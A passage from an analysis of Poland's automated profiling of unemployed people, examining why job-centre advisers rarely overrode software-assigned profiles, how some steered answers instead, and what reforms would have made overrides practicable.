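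Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that advisers changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, and that 49.3 per cent of advisers had changed at least one. Both figures come from a 2015 ministry document, so they cover only the system's early period. Later research puts the share of changed profiles below 4 per cent, so it may have risen. At the early rate, an adviser with the average caseload of 234 people would have changed one or two profiles.

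### The completed checklist

| Question | Answer | Finding | What would resolve an unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the adviser reject the profile, and does her decision take effect? | Yes | She made the final decision, and the software had a control for it | |
| Can she do so without penalty? | No | Changes meant extra work, and staff feared repercussions | |
| Is the error rate known? | No | The ministry chose the cut-offs to produce fixed shares, without estimating anyone's job prospects | |
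| Are the failure conditions known? | No | Auditors still found confusion over questions and answers in most offices they checked | |
| Is the case of the kind the system was built for? | Unknown | The answers left out some common obstacles to work, such as homelessness | A count of interviews in which no listed answer fitted |
| Does the evidence justify an override? | No | The ministry's handbook invited changes based on an impression of the person's attitude | |
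| Is there enough time? | No | The average interview took 5.2 minutes | |
| Has training taught advisers to spot wrong profiles? | Unknown | They had a handbook, but there are no known test results | Results of a test with deliberately wrong profiles |
| Do overrides improve decisions? | Unknown | The ministry's count shows how many profiles changed, not what happened next | Later employment of comparable people with and without a changed profile |

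### Authority and penalties

The adviser could move a man from profile III to profile II, but she couldn't leave him in III and add the one training course he needed, because each profile came with a closed list of help. In a 2016 survey described in the Sejm note, 54.1 per cent of the 327 offices that replied found the system too inflexible for this reason.

The adviser's final say also mattered legally. *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych*, an article on the profiling rules, points out that until May 2018 Polish law generally barred final decisions about a person based solely on automated processing.

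According to AlgorithmWatch, advisers rarely changed profiles, mostly because they lacked time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In many areas the computer's result was in effect the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) attributes such differences to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The "no" in the table therefore describes the system as a whole, and an auditor would have to ask the question again in each office.

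Advisers had less to fear from accepting a wrong profile because there was no procedure for appealing it. Some people complained under general administrative law instead. The Commissioner for Human Rights objected to the lack of a remedy and challenged the profiling rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, which decided the case on other grounds. *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Tribunal's judgment of 6 June, struck down the provision under which a minister, rather than parliament, had determined what personal data the system used. The Tribunal also notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the law on how offices set profiles. Neither the judgment nor the notice establishes whether advisers had real control.

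### What would have counted as a wrong profile

The statute quoted by the Constitutional Tribunal defined a profile as the range of help appropriate to a person's needs. By that definition, profile III was wrong for anyone who would have benefited from the help it closed off. But the ministry didn't build the formula to identify those people. A ministerial team and staff from eight offices discussed and agreed on the questions and the first scores. A statistician then adjusted the formula so that about 20 per cent of people would fall into profile I, 60 per cent into II and 20 per cent into III.

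In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent. It estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Their circumstances had not changed, so for each person whose profile differed, at least one of the two versions was wrong. One version must therefore have misplaced at least 5 per cent of the unemployed. If it was the first, advisers who openly changed 0.58 per cent of profiles corrected at most about one error in nine. (If the cut-offs merely reflected the budget, there was no right profile, and advisers had nothing to check the result against.)

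The most important error was denying people help that would have got them into work. The ministry could have measured it by giving some people in profile III, chosen at random, the help reserved for profile II. Suppose that after a year 30 per cent of 500 people given this help had jobs, compared with 20 per cent of 500 others left in profile III. The benefit would be 10 percentage points, give or take about 5, and the ministry would know that profiling was denying useful help to some people. Checking how many people in profile III found jobs would not have shown this. A low figure could mean that the formula had correctly identified people with poor prospects, or that they stayed unemployed because nobody helped them.

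Outsiders couldn't check much either. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?") that restricted access makes it hard to assess an algorithm's credibility.

### Failure conditions, unusual cases and evidence

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that in most of the offices it checked, unemployed people had trouble understanding some questions and there were doubts about how to interpret the suggested answers. According to the Sejm note, the auditors thought this could lead to the wrong profile. For example, one question asked what people were ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. Someone might agree to a long commute if the pay were good enough, but the adviser could only tick that answer or leave it blank. With a list of failure conditions, the adviser could have known to ask what wage the person needed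 and compare it with local vacancies.

The audit also found a risk of discrimination, according to AlgorithmWatch. The formula scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. These groups may well find it harder to get work, so their scores weren't necessarily inaccurate. The harm came from giving the least help to people with the worst scores. Advisers could hardly correct that case by case, and fixing it would have required changing the rules.

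The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers. None covered homelessness or a criminal record, which advisers told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska came up repeatedly. The software required an answer to every question, so the completed form didn't show when none of the answers fit. A "none of these" option, with a space to explain, would have shown the ministry how often this happened.

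The handbook gave advisers weak guidance on when to change a profile. They could do so if they sensed a "discrepancy between the attitude represented by the unemployed" and "his answers". That is little better than unease without a stated reason, and it encouraged advisers to look for dishonesty. A better ground would have been a documented fact that the questionnaire couldn't record. For example, an adviser would have had a good reason to move a homeless man out of profile III if the man had a hostel place from the following week and an employer willing to take him after a short course.

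### Time and training

According to the ministry's figures for December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. That allowed about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions, even if the adviser spent no time considering the result. Spending three minutes writing a justification would have lengthened the average interview by more than half.

The workload was especially heavy at first, because offices had to profile everyone already registered as well as new registrants. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each, according to research for the Panoptykon Foundation by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. But the initial rush doesn't fully explain the short interviews, since 69 per cent of interviews in 2015 still took four minutes or less. Many interviews took place in shared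 offices, where people may not want to mention an addiction or a prison sentence.

The ministry issued a handbook in 2014 and updated it in 2016. The first edition explained the procedure step by step, and the training materials warned that people might lie to get more help. Neither shows whether advisers could recognise a wrong profile. The ministry could have checked this with a seeded-error test, using profiles that experienced colleagues had unanimously rejected.

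### How advisers influenced the result without changing it

The count of changed profiles covers only what advisers did after the software produced a result. Advisers could also affect the result beforehand through the answers they entered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

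The earlier interviews by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe what advisers did when someone was homeless. One adviser ticked "too much competition" if employers wanted an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another kept asking questions until she found an obstacle on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

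Advisers also influenced profiling in less deliberate ways, by explaining confusing questions in their own words and sometimes skipping a question because they thought they knew the answer. An adviser might conclude from several refused job offers that a woman didn't want to work, when she had been caring for a sick parent who had since died. She couldn't correct this because she never saw what the adviser had ticked. AlgorithmWatch reported that staff in some offices adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

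So the 0.58 per cent may greatly understate how often advisers departed from what the questionnaire alone would have produced. Suppose advisers openly changed 6 profiles in 1,000 and steered another 50 through the answers. The log would contain only 6 changes, though advisers had in effect decided 56 cases. Nobody knows the real number, but the ministry could have estimated it by recording a sample of interviews with people's consent, having a second adviser fill in the questionnaire from each recording, and comparing the profiles.

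Steering the answers gave advisers some influence, but it was a poor substitute for an override. It left no recorded reason that anyone could check, and it corrupted the data the ministry would have needed to improve the questions. It also didn't always help the person concerned, since advisers who put homeless people in profile III cut them off from most of the help on offer. An auditor who saw only the low override rate might tell advisers to disagree more often, unaware that some were already disagreeing by steering the answers.

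### What would have made overrides practicable

Five changes would have helped. The first two are listed first because they address the two main reasons advisers gave for accepting profiles, which were lack of time, followed by fear. The order of the other three is a matter of judgment.

1. More time for the cases that mattered. If people had filled in the questionnaire themselves, an adviser could have interviewed only the 30 in every 100 whom the software put in profile III. The 520 minutes that 100 average interviews took would then have allowed about 17 minutes for each of the 30. She should also have checked a few of the others at random.
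2. The same treatment for accepting and changing a profile. The ministry could have removed the green warning and asked for reasons for some acceptances too, and office managers could have promised not to penalise changes made in good faith.
3. Smaller overrides. An adviser who could add one course or one job placement to profile III would have needed evidence only that this particular help was suitable.
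4. A better ground for changing a profile. The handbook could have asked for a fact showing that the person would benefit from help the profile ruled out, and the questionnaire could have had room for obstacles not on the list.
5. A test of the results. The random trial described above would have shown which people in profile III benefited from more help, so that advisers knew what to look for.

The first change would have meant showing people the possible answers, which the ministry opposed because it thought they might cheat. Some did manipulate their results after the scoring rules became public, according to AlgorithmWatch. But cheating could get people only into profile II, which gave them the right to apply for help, and the office could still have refused them a particular course.

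Even with all five changes, the system probably wasn't worth keeping. Advisers would have spent their extra time correcting a score that nobody had designed to measure needs or job prospects. In the 2016 survey, 44.6 per cent of offices said that profiling didn't help them direct support better, and 21.4 per cent found it hard to say. The remaining third or so presumably found it useful, perhaps because the questionnaire gave the interview some structure. Offices could have kept the questions for that purpose and dropped the profiles.

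The government's repeal bill removed the profiles. It let an office offer any unemployed person any help the law provided, based on an individual plan, and required the office to contact that person at least once every 60 days. But it didn't create more places on programmes. In 2011, before profiling, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people had received a place, and critics complained that advisers chose arbitrarily or favoured those who would easily find work anyway. The reform that introduced profiling had also strengthened the incentive to favour such people, by linking extra money for offices, some of it for staff bonuses, to the offices' results. A tool shown to identify who gains most from a course might help advisers choose more fairly, but the ministry would have had to build it from new data.
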